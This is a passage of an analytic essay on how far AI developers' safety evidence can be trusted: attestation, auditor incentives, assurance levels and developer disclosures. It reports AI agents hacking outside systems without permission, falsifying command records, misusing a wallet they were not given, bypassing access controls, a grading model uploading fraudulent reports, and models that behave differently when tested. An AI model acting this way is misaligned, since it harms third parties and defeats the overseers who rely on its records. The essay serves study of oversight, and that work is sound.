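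A simpler option for an auditor who is allowed to hold the weights is to rerun some of the questions. Since an honest rerun may not match exactly, Xia and colleagues point to methods that compare fingerprints of the model's internal activity. These methods require much less computation than full proofs, but their guarantees are statistical.

### Ways to cheat with an attested result

None of these methods shows that a test measures safety. Even a perfect proof that a model refused 500 dangerous requests doesn't show that it would refuse another, or one of the same requests in different words.

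They also don't show, by themselves, that customers get the model that took the test. The *Workshop on Assurance and Verification of AI Development (AViD)* lists this among its open questions. Schnabl and colleagues' design partly addresses this by letting customers use the model through an enclave, which first checks that the model's hash matches the audited one and then attaches the audit result to each reply. Where attesting every reply is too expensive, an inspector could ask for proofs of a random selection after the replies have gone out. If 5% of replies came from a different model, 100 such checks would have a 99.4% chance of including at least one of them.

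A matching hash does not rule out the kind of falsification that Volkswagen practised. A model that behaves better when it detects a test has the same weights, and therefore the same hash, during the test and afterwards. Instructions added to customers' requests can also change how a model behaves. Song's commitment covers these hidden instructions as well as the weights, which solves this second problem but not the first.

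A developer may also discard runs before it attests one. It can do this even with a single question, because language models usually choose their words partly at random. If a model gives a dangerous answer half the time, a developer that tries ten random seeds (the numbers that determine those choices) will get at least one harmless answer 99.9% of the time, and can then produce a valid proof of it. Solberg therefore requires a seed that the provider did not choose. An auditor can supply seeds for the official run, but needs other records to know how many versions of the model the developer tried beforehand.

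An unsafe developer will use whichever way of cheating is cheapest. Suppose attestation raises the cost of forging a test record from 0.27 to 10, but training a model to recognise the test and behave well costs 0.4. The effective forging cost k is then 0.4, and when half of all models are safe, the regulator can approve only 40% of attested records. This is better than the 27% possible without attestation, but far from what unforgeable evidence would achieve. The attested record may raise k further because it preserves the hash of the model that took the test, which investigators can use for comparison if the model later causes harm.

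## Certifiers and auditors: when a third party adds credibility

Even with a signed log or a cryptographic proof, someone still has to choose the test questions, supply the random seeds and judge what the score means. A receiver who lacks the skill or access to do this can rely on a certifier or auditor, a third party that examines the developer and reports what it finds. The receiver is then trusting the auditor instead of the developer, and so has to consider what the auditor gains from a favourable report.

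### What a monopoly certifier reveals

Even an honest certifier may have little reason to be informative. Alessandro Lizzeri's *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries* (1999) studies a certifier that can discover a product's quality without error and never lies about it. The certifier announces a fee and a rule for what it will publish. Sellers, who know their product's quality but can't prove it themselves, then decide whether to pay.

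Suppose again that quality is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The certifier charges 0.49 and publishes only that a seller has paid for an inspection. If every seller pays, buyers learn nothing about quality from the certificate and offer the average value, 0.5, for a certified product. They assume that a product without a certificate is the worst possible and offer 0 for it. Every seller therefore gains 0.01 by paying, including the owner of the best product, who has no way to prove more. The certifier collects nearly everything the sellers earn.

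Lizzeri finds that when some products aren't worth selling at all, a monopoly certifier reveals little more than whether a product is worth selling. The approval game has a similar outcome. Suppose a certifier charges developers 0.99 for each pass. It earns about 0.50 per developer if it passes only safe models, and about 0.62 if it also passes a quarter of the unsafe ones, the most the regulator will tolerate. Passing those unsafe models lowers the regulator's average payoff from 0.5 to 0.

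Lizzeri shows that competition between certifiers can lead to full disclosure. If a rival charges 0.1 and publishes each product's exact quality, a seller with quality 0.9 can get 0.8 after the fee instead of 0.01. Every seller with quality above 0.11 does better with the rival, so the first certifier's certificate then marks a product as one of the worst.

That argument assumes that good sellers gain from more detailed proof, and in the approval game they don't. A safe developer that already wins approval with a lenient certifier's certificate would switch to a stricter certifier only for a lower fee, and an unsafe developer would avoid the stricter one. Competition for developers may therefore make certificates cheaper without making them more informative. The regulator would have to create demand for strict certifiers by refusing certificates from lenient ones.

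### When the audited party chooses and pays

Companies that issue bonds usually choose and pay the agencies that rate them. Before the 2008 financial crisis, agencies gave their highest rating to many mortgage-backed securities that later failed. Economists then modelled how this could happen.

Ratings can mislead even if every agency is honest. In *Ratings Shopping and Asset Complexity* (2009), Vasiliki Skreta and Laura Veldkamp model issuers who collect several unbiased ratings and publish the best. Agencies tend to agree about simple assets, so issuers gain little by shopping around. Agencies disagree more about complex assets, so the published ratings are too high, and adding agencies inflates them further.

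If a developer in the approval game hires two honest auditors and shows only the more favourable report, a pass becomes weaker evidence. The effect is the same as secretly running the test twice and hiding a failure, as long as the auditors' mistakes are independent. Auditors of AI models have few settled methods, so their verdicts may well differ enough to make it worthwhile for developers to shop for a favourable one.

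*The Credit Ratings Game* (2012), by Patrick Bolton, Xavier Freixas and Joel Shapiro, models rating agencies that can lie. An agency that inflates a rating wins the fee but risks its reputation. Suppose the fee is 0.1, an inflated rating has a 5% chance of coming to light, and exposure would cost the agency future profits worth 1. The expected loss is 0.05, which is less than the fee, so the agency profits by inflating. Bolton and colleagues find that agencies are more likely to inflate ratings in booms and when more investors take ratings at face value. They also find that competition can produce worse outcomes than monopoly because issuers can turn to another agency.

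*Rating the Raters* (2009), by Jérôme Mathis, James McAndrews and Jean-Charles Rochet, shows that concern for reputation keeps a rating agency honest only if enough of its income comes from business other than rating complex products. If most of its income comes from those products, the agency is certain to inflate ratings once its reputation is good enough. An AI auditor would face a similar risk if it depended on a few large developers for most of its income.

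### How much a small doubt about the auditor costs

*Persuasion via Weak Institutions* (Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin, 2022) assumes that an institution can be pressured and analyzes how this affects the credibility of its report. A sender publicly announces the rule the institution will use to produce the report. With probability χ, the institution follows that rule. Otherwise, the sender learns the truth and writes the report. The receiver sees the report but not who wrote it.

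In the approval game, suppose an auditor announces that it will pass safe models and fail unsafe ones. A developer that gets to write its own report always writes a pass. All safe models therefore pass, along with a share 1 − χ of unsafe ones, and the regulator's belief after a pass is

0.5 ÷ [0.5 + 0.5(1 − χ)] = 1 ÷ (2 − χ)

If the regulator approves every model with a pass, its average payoff is 0.5 − 2(1 − χ).

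| Chance χ that the auditor follows its rule | Unsafe models that pass | Belief after a pass | Regulator's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 0.95 | 5% | 0.95 | 0.40 |
| 0.9 | 10% | 0.91 | 0.30 |
| 0.8 | 20% | 0.83 | 0.10 |
| 0.75 | 25% | 0.80 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 30% | 0.77 | 0 (it refuses everyone) |

At χ = 0.9, the auditor follows its rule nine times in ten, but the audit is worth 40% less to the regulator than at χ = 1. The drop is this large because the regulator loses four times as much by approving an unsafe model as it gains by approving a safe one. Safe developers all still pass, so they lose nothing until χ drops below 0.75. Then a pass no longer justifies approval, and their chance of approval falls from 100% to zero.

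When the loss from approving an unsafe model is larger, a smaller chance of interference is enough to make the audit worthless. If the loss were 99 instead of 4, the regulator would need to be 99% sure a model was safe before approving it, and a chance of interference just over 1% would make the audit worthless. If the loss is 4 and 90% of models are safe, the regulator approves models even without an audit, so the audit helps only by catching unsafe ones. The regulator's payoff is then 0.5 + 0.4χ, of which the audit contributes 0.4χ.

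So far the auditor's rule has been as strict as possible. A developer that could choose the rule would have the auditor pass as many unsafe models as the regulator will tolerate. The rule could pass 25% of unsafe models when χ is 1, but only 17% when χ is 0.9, because the developer's interference already causes some false passes. When χ is 0.75, the developer has to choose the strictest rule.

A receiver can even gain from this pressure to be strict. In the main example of Lipnowski and colleagues, a country's leader wants a firm to invest as much as possible, and the central bank reports on the economy, which is equally likely to be good or bad. The firm makes a large investment (2) if it is at least 75% sure the economy is good, none if it is at least 75% sure the economy is bad, and a small one (1) otherwise. If the bank is fully credible, the leader chooses a vague report that produces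 large and small investments equally often, for an average of 1.5. The firm's expected profit is then 0.25, no more than it would earn without a report.

If χ is 2/3, the vague report no longer persuades the firm to make a large investment, so the leader has to commission a report that reveals the truth. Average investment falls to 1.33, but the firm's profit rises to 0.33 because it now avoids investing in some bad years. If χ falls any further, no report can justify a large investment. The firm makes a small one whatever the bank reports, and its profit returns to 0.25.

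The value of a report can also collapse at the slightest doubt. The 2019 version of *Persuasion via Weak Institutions* adds a very large investment, worth 10 to the leader, that the firm will make only if it is certain that the economy is good. A fully credible bank can provide that certainty half the time, which gives the leader 5 on average. If there is any chance of interference, the firm can never be certain, and the leader's payoff drops to 1.5. (The paper prints 0.75, which would fit payoffs half as large.)

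Such a collapse requires special circumstances. In *Perfect Bayesian Persuasion*, Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin (2024) show that when the receiver has a finite number of actions, a tiny loss of credibility reduces the sender's payoff only slightly, as long as every action that is ever best for the receiver is strictly best at some belief. The very large investment fails this condition because even a firm certain of a good economy finds the ordinary large investment equally attractive. Approval and refusal both satisfy it, so an auditor with a 1% chance of giving way is still useful in the approval game when the loss from an unsafe model is 4.

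A developer's interference with an audit does damage only when the model is unsafe, since the developer and the auditor would both pass a safe model. Lipnowski and colleagues similarly find that a sender addressing a large audience benefits most from an institution that resists pressure when the news is bad. A developer that wants a convincing audit should therefore, above all, give up control over unfavourable findings.

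### Changing who pays pollution auditors

A field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat shows how much an auditor's incentives can matter. The state required many industrial plants to submit a yearly pollution audit by an outside firm, which the plant chose and paid. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the state's pollution regulator for two years and reported the results in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

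The researchers randomly divided 473 plants into two groups. One group kept the existing system. In the other, the researchers randomly assigned auditors to plants, and a central fund paid each auditor a fixed fee, so a plant could neither choose a lenient auditor nor withhold payment from a strict one. Independent technical staff also repeated a random sample of the auditors' measurements. In the second year, auditors' pay depended partly on their accuracy in these checks.

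Under the existing system, auditors' readings clustered just below the legal limits. For particulates, an air pollutant, auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit, when the true figure was 59%. If the auditors were right about that 7%, then 52% of all plants passed the audit despite breaking the limit, and 41% passed and complied. A favourable audit therefore raised the probability that a plant complied from 41% to only 44%.

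Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. If that reduction applied equally to particulates and the plants hadn't changed, a favourable audit would have raised the probability of compliance to about 80%. Some firms audited plants in both groups and reported more truthfully where the new rules applied, so the improvement came from the incentives and not just from more honest firms taking part.

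Plants in the second group also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the worst polluters cut the most. Accurate audits gave plants a reason to pollute less because the regulator could penalise serious violations.

The researchers introduced random assignment, central payment and repeated measurements together, so the main comparison can't show how much each contributed. Repeated measurements may also be harder to arrange for AI. A second reading from the same chimney shows fairly clearly whether the first was reported honestly, but two competent auditors might reach different conclusions about whether an AI model would misbehave. Random assignment and central payment don't depend on such a clear check, but random assignment requires several qualified auditors to choose from.

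### Assurance levels for AI developers

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose independent audits of the companies that build the most capable AI systems. Auditors would see confidential information, verify the companies' claims about safety and security, and compare their practices with relevant standards. The audits would cover whole organisations, including models that a company uses only internally, because a model can cause harm even if it is never released.

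The proposal defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how much confidence an audit can support. The assumptions left to the reader follow from what the auditors can and can't check at each level:

| Level | What the auditors do | What a reader still has to assume | Feasibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Examine mainly one system, relying heavily on information from the company | The company's information is accurate and complete, and its other systems and practices don't create unexamined risks | The best of current practice |
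| AAL-2 | See more confidential information, rely less on the company's statements and consider risks across the company | The company has not misled them about what they couldn't check | A near-term goal for the leading companies |
| AAL-3 | Take less for granted and assess the relevant systems, processes and risks more fully | The company has not carried out a deception thorough enough to survive this scrutiny | Not yet feasible |
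| AAL-4 | Rule out any deception by the company that would matter to the conclusions | The auditors are competent and honest | Not yet feasible |

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a starting point for all frontier developers. In the approval game, a developer that passed at that level could still cheat in some of the easiest ways, such as submitting a version of the model that behaves unusually well.

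The levels concern deception by the company, and a more thorough audit doesn't by itself make the auditor more independent. The proposal deals with independence separately. Auditors would disclose financial ties, and staff would have to wait before moving between auditors and developers. Standard contracts would make it harder for companies to shop for a lenient auditor. Companies could correct factual errors but not influence the conclusions. A non-profit body would oversee the auditors using government-approved standards and could withdraw their accreditation.

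The proposal is less definite about how auditors should be paid. It calls for urgent work on alternatives that make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit, but the researchers in Gujarat had already tried one. Several of the proposal's many contributors work for organisations that assess or insure AI systems and could gain from a larger market for audits. The recommendations therefore deserve close examination, though the proposed restrictions would also apply to those organisations.

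Audits also go out of date. A company may change a model, the software around it or its safeguards within days of an assessment. Brundage and colleagues therefore want each conclusion to state the conditions it depends on and to expire automatically when those conditions no longer hold. Without such a rule, a developer could keep citing a favourable audit of a cautious system after making that system less cautious.

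AI developers have promised little independent scrutiny so far. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve companies' safety frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. None of the twelve commits to letting outside evaluators publish their findings without interference, and seven scored zero on the involvement of internal auditors.

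These scores measure written commitments, and a company may allow more freedom in practice than it promises. But without the promise, it can wait to see the findings before deciding whether to allow their publication. A reader who sees only favourable outside reports then can't tell whether evaluators found nothing wrong or companies withheld the unfavourable reports.

### METR's investigation of OpenAI's agents

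In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skills, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, to examine the agents' behaviour. OpenAI (2026) announced beforehand that the two would publish the terms of their engagement along with their findings, so outsiders can see in unusual detail how the arrangement worked.

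Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, describe six days of work at OpenAI's premises. The plan was for two days, but OpenAI invited them back twice after they pointed out gaps in the data. They interviewed nine OpenAI researchers and received about 1,300 transcripts of agents' work, including the agents' written reasoning. They also received 1.2 million entries from a message board the agents had set up without permission.

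OpenAI selected the first 285 or so transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion, so the investigators initially had to trust its selection. After receiving a larger set, they drew 100 messages at random from the board and looked for the agents that wrote them. They concluded that the agents in their dataset accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. A check like this lets an auditor rely less on a company's assurances.

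Wijk and colleagues still had to take OpenAI's word on other points. They could request data but had no direct access to the company's systems. OpenAI attested that the transcripts it gave them were unredacted. They had almost no transcripts from a period before 7 July, and OpenAI attested that no critical steps were missing from it. They also couldn't run the internal model behind about 95% of the agents in the attack, and OpenAI told them its own researchers no longer had access to it either.

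That restriction ruled out experiments on how the model would behave in slightly different circumstances. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR considers access for such experiments necessary for a full investigation. METR also wants to be able to search training data for similar incidents, which could show how the behaviour arose.

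There was so much material that the investigators also depended on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse most of it, although copies of that model made up about 5% of the agents in the attack. They caught it making errors and describing other agents' behaviour too charitably, and they could not rule out that it had misled them deliberately. The records were not fully reliable either. In at least 96 transcripts, agents had made it look as if they had run one command when they had run another. The cases the investigators found were small and obvious experiments, but an auditor of AI agents has to consider that the agents, as well as the company, may falsify evidence.

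METR and Redwood took no fee, but the investigators used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI set the period under investigation, 26 June to 13 July, and agreed to seven questions, one of which it had proposed. Even honest answers can leave the most important risks unexamined when the questions are narrow. These questions covered what the agents did and why, but not whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate, how training had produced the behaviour or whether it was part of a wider pattern. The agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own infrastructure was also out of scope.

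OpenAI also had considerable control over publication. The investigators could describe the scope and main terms of their work, but OpenAI could remove any other non-public information. It allowed only 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, compared with more than 100 in the private version of the report, and the investigators paraphrased others. They also changed the report's emphasis and tone, among other things, in response to OpenAI's comments.

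The report partly offsets this control by stating at the top that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions. In the model of Lipnowski and colleagues, the receiver can't distinguish an altered report from a genuine one. An auditor that can announce an important deletion removes some of that uncertainty, because readers can then treat the gap as possible bad news. Readers still can't tell how the report would have read without OpenAI's comments on tone, or what the investigators might have found with a wider scope.

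A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior* argued against calling the report independent, because OpenAI could refuse access next time if it disliked the findings. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that they knew a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions. They still stand by their conclusions.

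The report contains much that is unflattering to OpenAI, including the finding that about 700 agents joined the attack. That is some evidence of independence, but Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI had already disclosed the secret message board at a conference three weeks earlier. An auditor shows less independence by publishing bad news that is already partly known than by publishing something the company had hoped to keep quiet.

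METR's other work is a somewhat better test. METR lists exercises in 2026 in which its staff looked for weaknesses in the systems Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor their own agents, and it reported new vulnerabilities in both companies' systems. It also lists five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports between October 2025 and November 2026. Repeated work builds METR's expertise and gives it a reputation to protect, but also gives it more to lose if a developer stops cooperating. Not charging developers a fee removes only its financial dependence on them.

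Other arrangements give the reviewer more freedom to investigate and publish. After its models broke into outside systems during tests, Anthropic signed an agreement for METR to investigate for eight weeks, with an option to extend. METR may see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and Anthropic's employees may share confidential information with it. METR (2026) published both its original review of a section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and an updated review written in anticipation of Anthropic's revisions, with an appendix explaining the differences. It also promised to publish another update if Anthropic's final changes materially affected its opinion. Readers can compare the two versions to judge whether METR softened its conclusions.

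## What AI developers publish about safety, and how much weight it can bear

Most statements about the safety of AI models reach the public without an auditor checking them. Developers make these statements in system cards, safety frameworks, incident reports and answers to journalists, and often mix several kinds in one document. A developer may use the same system card to promise to keep monitoring a model, describe how staff tested it, report its score on a virology test and conclude that it is safe to release. Readers have reason to trust some of these statements much more than others.

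How much a developer's safety statement should change a reader's mind depends on how much more likely a developer with a safe model is to make it than one with an unsafe model (the likelihood ratio). If both are equally likely to make it, the statement is not evidence that the model is safe.

### Five kinds of safety statement

| Statement | Who could falsify it, and at what cost | Who could check it | How far a reader should move |
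|---|---|---|---|
| Promise about future conduct | The company, for nothing now and a possible loss later | Anyone, later, if the promise is specific and the conduct is visible | Hardly at all, until the company has kept it when that was costly |
| Description of internal process | The company, at the risk of a leak | Employees, and auditors with inside access | Slightly, or further if an auditor has confirmed it |
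| Reported test score | The company, by lying, or more safely by testing weakly or choosing among results | Anyone with the same model and test | Moderately, if the company documents how it ran the test |
| Argument that scores imply safety | The company, for nothing, though bad reasoning is visible | Any expert, if the company states its premises | As far as the reasoning goes, and not at all if there is none |
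| Admission against interest | The company, but it usually has no reason to | The people or organisations affected | A long way on whether the event happened, much less on how the company compares with others |

Nobody has measured likelihood ratios for these statements, so the last column is a judgement based on the theory.

### Promises and descriptions of internal process

A company's promise is weak evidence when it is made, but it can become more informative later if it was specific enough for readers to see whether the company kept it. *STREAM (ChemBio)* quotes a commitment by OpenAI to publish, among other things, "our reasoning for the deployment decision". Readers can look for that reasoning in a system card. Anthropic's commitment to release "key information" about its evaluations, apart from sensitive details, is harder to test because Anthropic decides what is key and what is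 sensitive.

Even a specific promise restrains a company only if the company expects to lose at least as much as it gains by breaking it. If readers would notice a broken promise 30% of the time, the loss when they notice has to be at least 3.3 times the gain. Readers can easily notice a missing explanation in a system card, but few customers are likely to change supplier over it.

Descriptions of internal process are harder for outsiders to check, so detail matters more. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* that OpenAI said in October 2026 it had blocked its models from the live internet during training and evaluation. That statement is specific enough for one log entry to disprove, whereas nobody could disprove a general claim that a company is strengthening its safety practices.

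Employees are in the best position to contradict such descriptions. David Robinson wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, according to *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (The News International, 2026). He resigned after three and a half years and explained why in *The Atlantic* on 3 October 2026. He argued that OpenAI releases products, looks for problems and then improves its safeguards, an approach that "guarantees periodic failures", and that the failures grow as the systems become more capable (Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'*, 2026). He repeated in an NPR interview that the culture is broken (Simon, *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*, 2026). OpenAI answered that it continues to improve its safety measures.

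Robinson's complaint is about culture and pace. A reader could accept all of it and still believe the test scores in the 12 reports, but should put less trust in OpenAI's accounts of how carefully it works. How much less depends on how much more likely such a resignation is at a careless company than at a careful one. If it is three times as likely, a reader who had thought OpenAI equally likely to be careless or careful should now put the chance that it is careless at 75%. OpenAI's answer does little to lower that figure, because either kind of company would give it.

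One resignation is still a small sample, and few employees speak publicly. Bot Mutiny also relays a *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI had parted ways with three safety researchers over an alleged leak. No link to Robinson's departure is known. Whatever happened in that case, fear of dismissal would lower the detection chance d, making false descriptions of process safer to publish.

### What reported test scores leave out

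Many developers test whether a model could help someone make a chemical or biological weapon. The STREAM standard lists what readers need to know about such tests, including the number of questions, how the testers graded answers, how they got the model to perform at its best and how human experts did. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied it to three reports from spring 2025:

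| Model and test | Criteria at least partly met |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's o3, a test on laboratory protocols | 11 of 20 |
| OpenAI's o3, long-form questions on biological risk | 8 of 22 |
| Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, best-documented test | 11 of 23 |
| Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, best-documented tests | 5 of 19 |

These three reports were among the most detailed of the time. Some other companies published no report for their main model, or too little to score. Between them, the three reports at least partly met 16 of 23 criteria, so each company could have improved a good deal by copying the others. None of the reports gave an example question, described in full how testers drew out the model's abilities, or stated concretely what result would have overturned the conclusion.

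Reed and colleagues helped write the standard they applied, and the companies had published their reports before it existed. Scoring also required judgement. Two of the researchers usually rated each test separately, then all three settled disagreements, and they invited each company's safety team to object.

Two examples show how an omission can mislead even when every number is genuine. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on a virology test, which suggests no progress. OpenAI had used an easier format with one correct answer per question. When SecureBio, which developed the test, later required models to find every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 35%. SecureBio published its recommended format only after OpenAI's report, so OpenAI had not ignored it. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. Adding human scores shows that the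 model beat experts on three of the six tests and plausibly matched them on the rest, although the experts had taken a harder version of one test.

Missing detail is common well beyond weapons tests. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) collected about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models in *EVALUATION CARDS*. In their data, 96.5% of the combinations of model, test and metric lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. In 180 cases where both the developer and an outsider had reported a result, the outsiders supplied 16.6% of the basic settings on average and the developers supplied none. Some of these gaps may come from the database rather than the original reports.

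Organisations rarely check each other's results. For 98.2% of the pairs of model and test, only one party had reported a score. Reuel and colleagues could compare the same metric across organisations in 181 cases, and the scores differed by more than their 5% threshold in 94 of them. They made no allowance for chance variation, so these differences are not evidence of dishonesty, but the differences do show that a reader can't assume a second tester would get the same score.

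### How much companies disclose overall

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores companies out of 100 for transparency about their data, computing power, models, testing and customers. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports an average of 40.7 across 13 companies, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95. xAI and Midjourney each scored 14, and Stanford HAI notes that neither shared any information about its models' risks or what it does to reduce them.

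Changes to the index may explain part of the fall, since it had new criteria and covered Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time. But most companies that were scored in both years did worse. Meta fell by 29 points, OpenAI by 14 and Anthropic by 5. AI21 Labs also stopped publishing its training compute and energy use, which it had disclosed a year earlier.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI ranked in the middle of the index. Wan and colleagues suggest that large companies want to avoid a very low ranking but have little reason to aim for a high one. Unraveling stops for the same reason in the approval game, where a developer that already has approval gains nothing by proving more. The index measures only how much a company discloses, so a company could score well by describing a dangerous model in detail.

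More developers now publish something about safety. Free Systems' *Model Cards*, an online guide, covers 28 cards from nine companies, including one each from xAI and DeepSeek. Most of the cards are from 2026. According to the guide, the September 2026 card for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is about 28,000 words long. That length is weak evidence that the developer took care, now that writing takes so little effort.

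An unfavourable finding about Astra is more informative. Developers monitor models partly by reading their chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. Fortune (2026) reports that in OpenAI's evaluations, Astra's chain of thought revealed substantially less about potential misbehaviour. OpenAI had no commercial reason to invent this finding, which makes reassurances based on monitoring Astra less convincing.

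### Whether the scores support the conclusion

A developer that reports every detail of a test still has to explain why the result means the model is safe. In June 2025, Zach Stein-Perlman argued that the leading companies usually leave out this explanation (*AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, AI Lab Watch).

OpenAI said its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats, and so had not crossed its threshold for high risk. On one of the four biology tests it reported, o3 did so well that OpenAI considered the test nearly exhausted. On the others, OpenAI's models matched or beat human experts. OpenAI didn't explain why these results put o3 below the threshold, or what result would have put it above. Anthropic gave thresholds for many of its tests of Claude Sonnet 4 but mostly didn't say what they meant or which tests its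 conclusion depended on.

An argument is the easiest kind of safety statement to check, because a reader can see whether the conclusion follows without access to the model. A company with a good argument would also lose little by publishing it, so leaving it out is hard to excuse and is a reason for scepticism.

AI Lab Watch also criticises elicitation, the work of getting a model to perform at its best. Testers who give a model too few tools or attempts will underestimate it:

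- Anthropic scored its Claude Sonnet 3.6 model at 0.21 on a set of AI research tasks, where METR had earlier got 0.51 from the same model.
- Other researchers repeated some of Meta's hacking tests with better elicitation, and performance on one set rose from 5% to 100%.
- Google DeepMind raised a score on AI research from about 0.15 to about 0.72 when it recalculated the result to allow several attempts.

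Stein-Perlman calls these cherry-picked examples, since too little information is public for a systematic comparison.

Weak elicitation is a particularly low-risk way for a developer to mislead. It takes less effort than careful testing, nobody has to lie, and an outsider can't easily distinguish it from haste. Suppose safe models always pass a test for dangerous abilities and careful testers catch 90% of unsafe ones. A pass then raises the regulator's estimate of the probability that a model is safe from 0.5 to 0.91. If careless testers catch only 50%, a pass from them raises it to 0.67, which is too low for approval.

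If half of developers test carelessly and the regulator can't tell which, a pass is worth 0.77, so the regulator refuses everyone. Careful developers could win approval by documenting their elicitation well enough for the regulator to tell them apart from the careless ones.

Developers have some good replies to these criticisms. Anthropic gave a proper argument that failure on one set of hacking challenges is evidence of safety, because a model probably has to solve them consistently before it can help much with real operations. It also noted that its scores on the AI research tasks were not directly comparable with METR's. OpenAI explained clearly that it had changed the protocol test from multiple choice to open questions to make it harder and more realistic. Developers also have a reason to withhold some details, which could help an attacker, or reach the training data of later models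 and spoil the test.

To limit the risk of helping an attacker, a developer can show sensitive details to an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, and print that body's statement in its report, as *STREAM (ChemBio)* recommends. Publishing one example question also does little damage to a private test. Neither security nor protecting the test explains why a company would leave out the score that would have changed its conclusion.

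### Admissions against interest

A developer that wants approval has no obvious reason to invent bad news about itself. In the approval game, a developer that admits its model is unsafe loses an approval worth 1, so the regulator can believe the admission without a supporting record. Real admissions are less complete, and a company may choose which ones to make.

OpenAI's recent disclosures began after outside researchers reported on 4 September 2026 that its agents had written about 17,000 posts on a nearly abandoned German wiki for software developers. OpenAI acknowledged the next day that it had not disclosed the incident, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). Gizmodo quotes the company as saying it was "past time for us to define standards" for sharing such incidents.

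OpenAI disclosed six more safety incidents on 16 September and introduced an internal process for reporting safety problems (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). The incident reports were the first under its new disclosure framework (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). By 16 October, its disclosure page listed 19 incidents. Most of these dated from May or June, and OpenAI took months to find or report them.

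In one case that OpenAI rated critical, an internal model bypassed a government website's access controls and downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data. The question of whether this was ethical came up several times in its written reasoning. A second AI model, which graded the work, did not consistently mark it down. In another case, a model found a cryptocurrency wallet that testers had not given it and used the wallet to make a payment. In the most recent case, from 6 October, a grading model tried to upload fraudulent reports about an evaluation.

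There is little reason to doubt that these events happened, but it is much harder to tell whether the list is complete. In mid-October, OpenAI added four incidents from June, three of which it had discovered only in August or September. OpenAI also did not name the government website, so the site's operator can't easily confirm or dispute the account.

The number of problems a developer admits to is a poor guide to how it compares with its rivals. Suppose a careful developer's agents misbehave 10 times and it notices 8 cases, while a careless developer's agents misbehave 40 times and it notices 4. If both publish everything they notice, the careful developer looks twice as bad. If readers punish it for this, every developer has a reason to stop looking for misbehavior.

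A company may also admit mainly what others are likely to expose. If admitting an incident does it one-fifth as much harm as being exposed by someone else, it does better to come forward only when the chance of exposure is above 20%. The wiki report probably raised OpenAI's estimate of that chance. This doesn't make the later admissions less true, but they don't show that OpenAI would disclose an incident that nobody else could find. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Fortune that voluntary disclosure has its limits.

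Bad news is also less credible when it advertises a product. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its unreleased model Claude Mythos Preview had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software. The company restricted access to the model while helping defenders fix them. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) recounts that OpenAI's chief executive called this "fear-based marketing". Customers did learn from the announcement that Anthropic had an unusually capable model. That is a reason to want evidence beyond the company's word, such as the vulnerabilities themselves, which the makers of the affected software can check.

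Many admissions make a model look capable and its developer look bad. The hospital-data case shows that OpenAI's model was persistent and resourceful, which some customers may like, and that OpenAI took a long time to notice what it had done, which no customer will like. Readers can be more confident of the second point. The fraudulent grading reports have no advertising value.

### When the tested model is a second interested party

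Even an honest developer can publish misleading results if its model behaves differently during tests. The model then influences the evidence much as a sender does. Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues (2025) analyse this with game theory in *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour*. For their analysis to apply, the model only has to behave as if it were pursuing a goal, as even the software in Volkswagen's cars did. It doesn't have to be conscious or have desires.

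In their example, a company runs 1,000 tests on a coding assistant and releases it only if it never misbehaves. Half of all such models are misaligned, meaning that they work towards something their developers did not intend. The chance that a misaligned model passes depends on how it behaves, and so does the belief that a pass can justify:

| Behaviour of a misaligned model | Chance of passing 1,000 tests | Belief after a pass that the model is aligned |
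|---|---|---|
| Misbehaves at random on 1% of tasks | 0.004% | 99.996% |
| Can't tell tests from real use, and misbehaves at the rate that serves its goal best | 37% | 73% |
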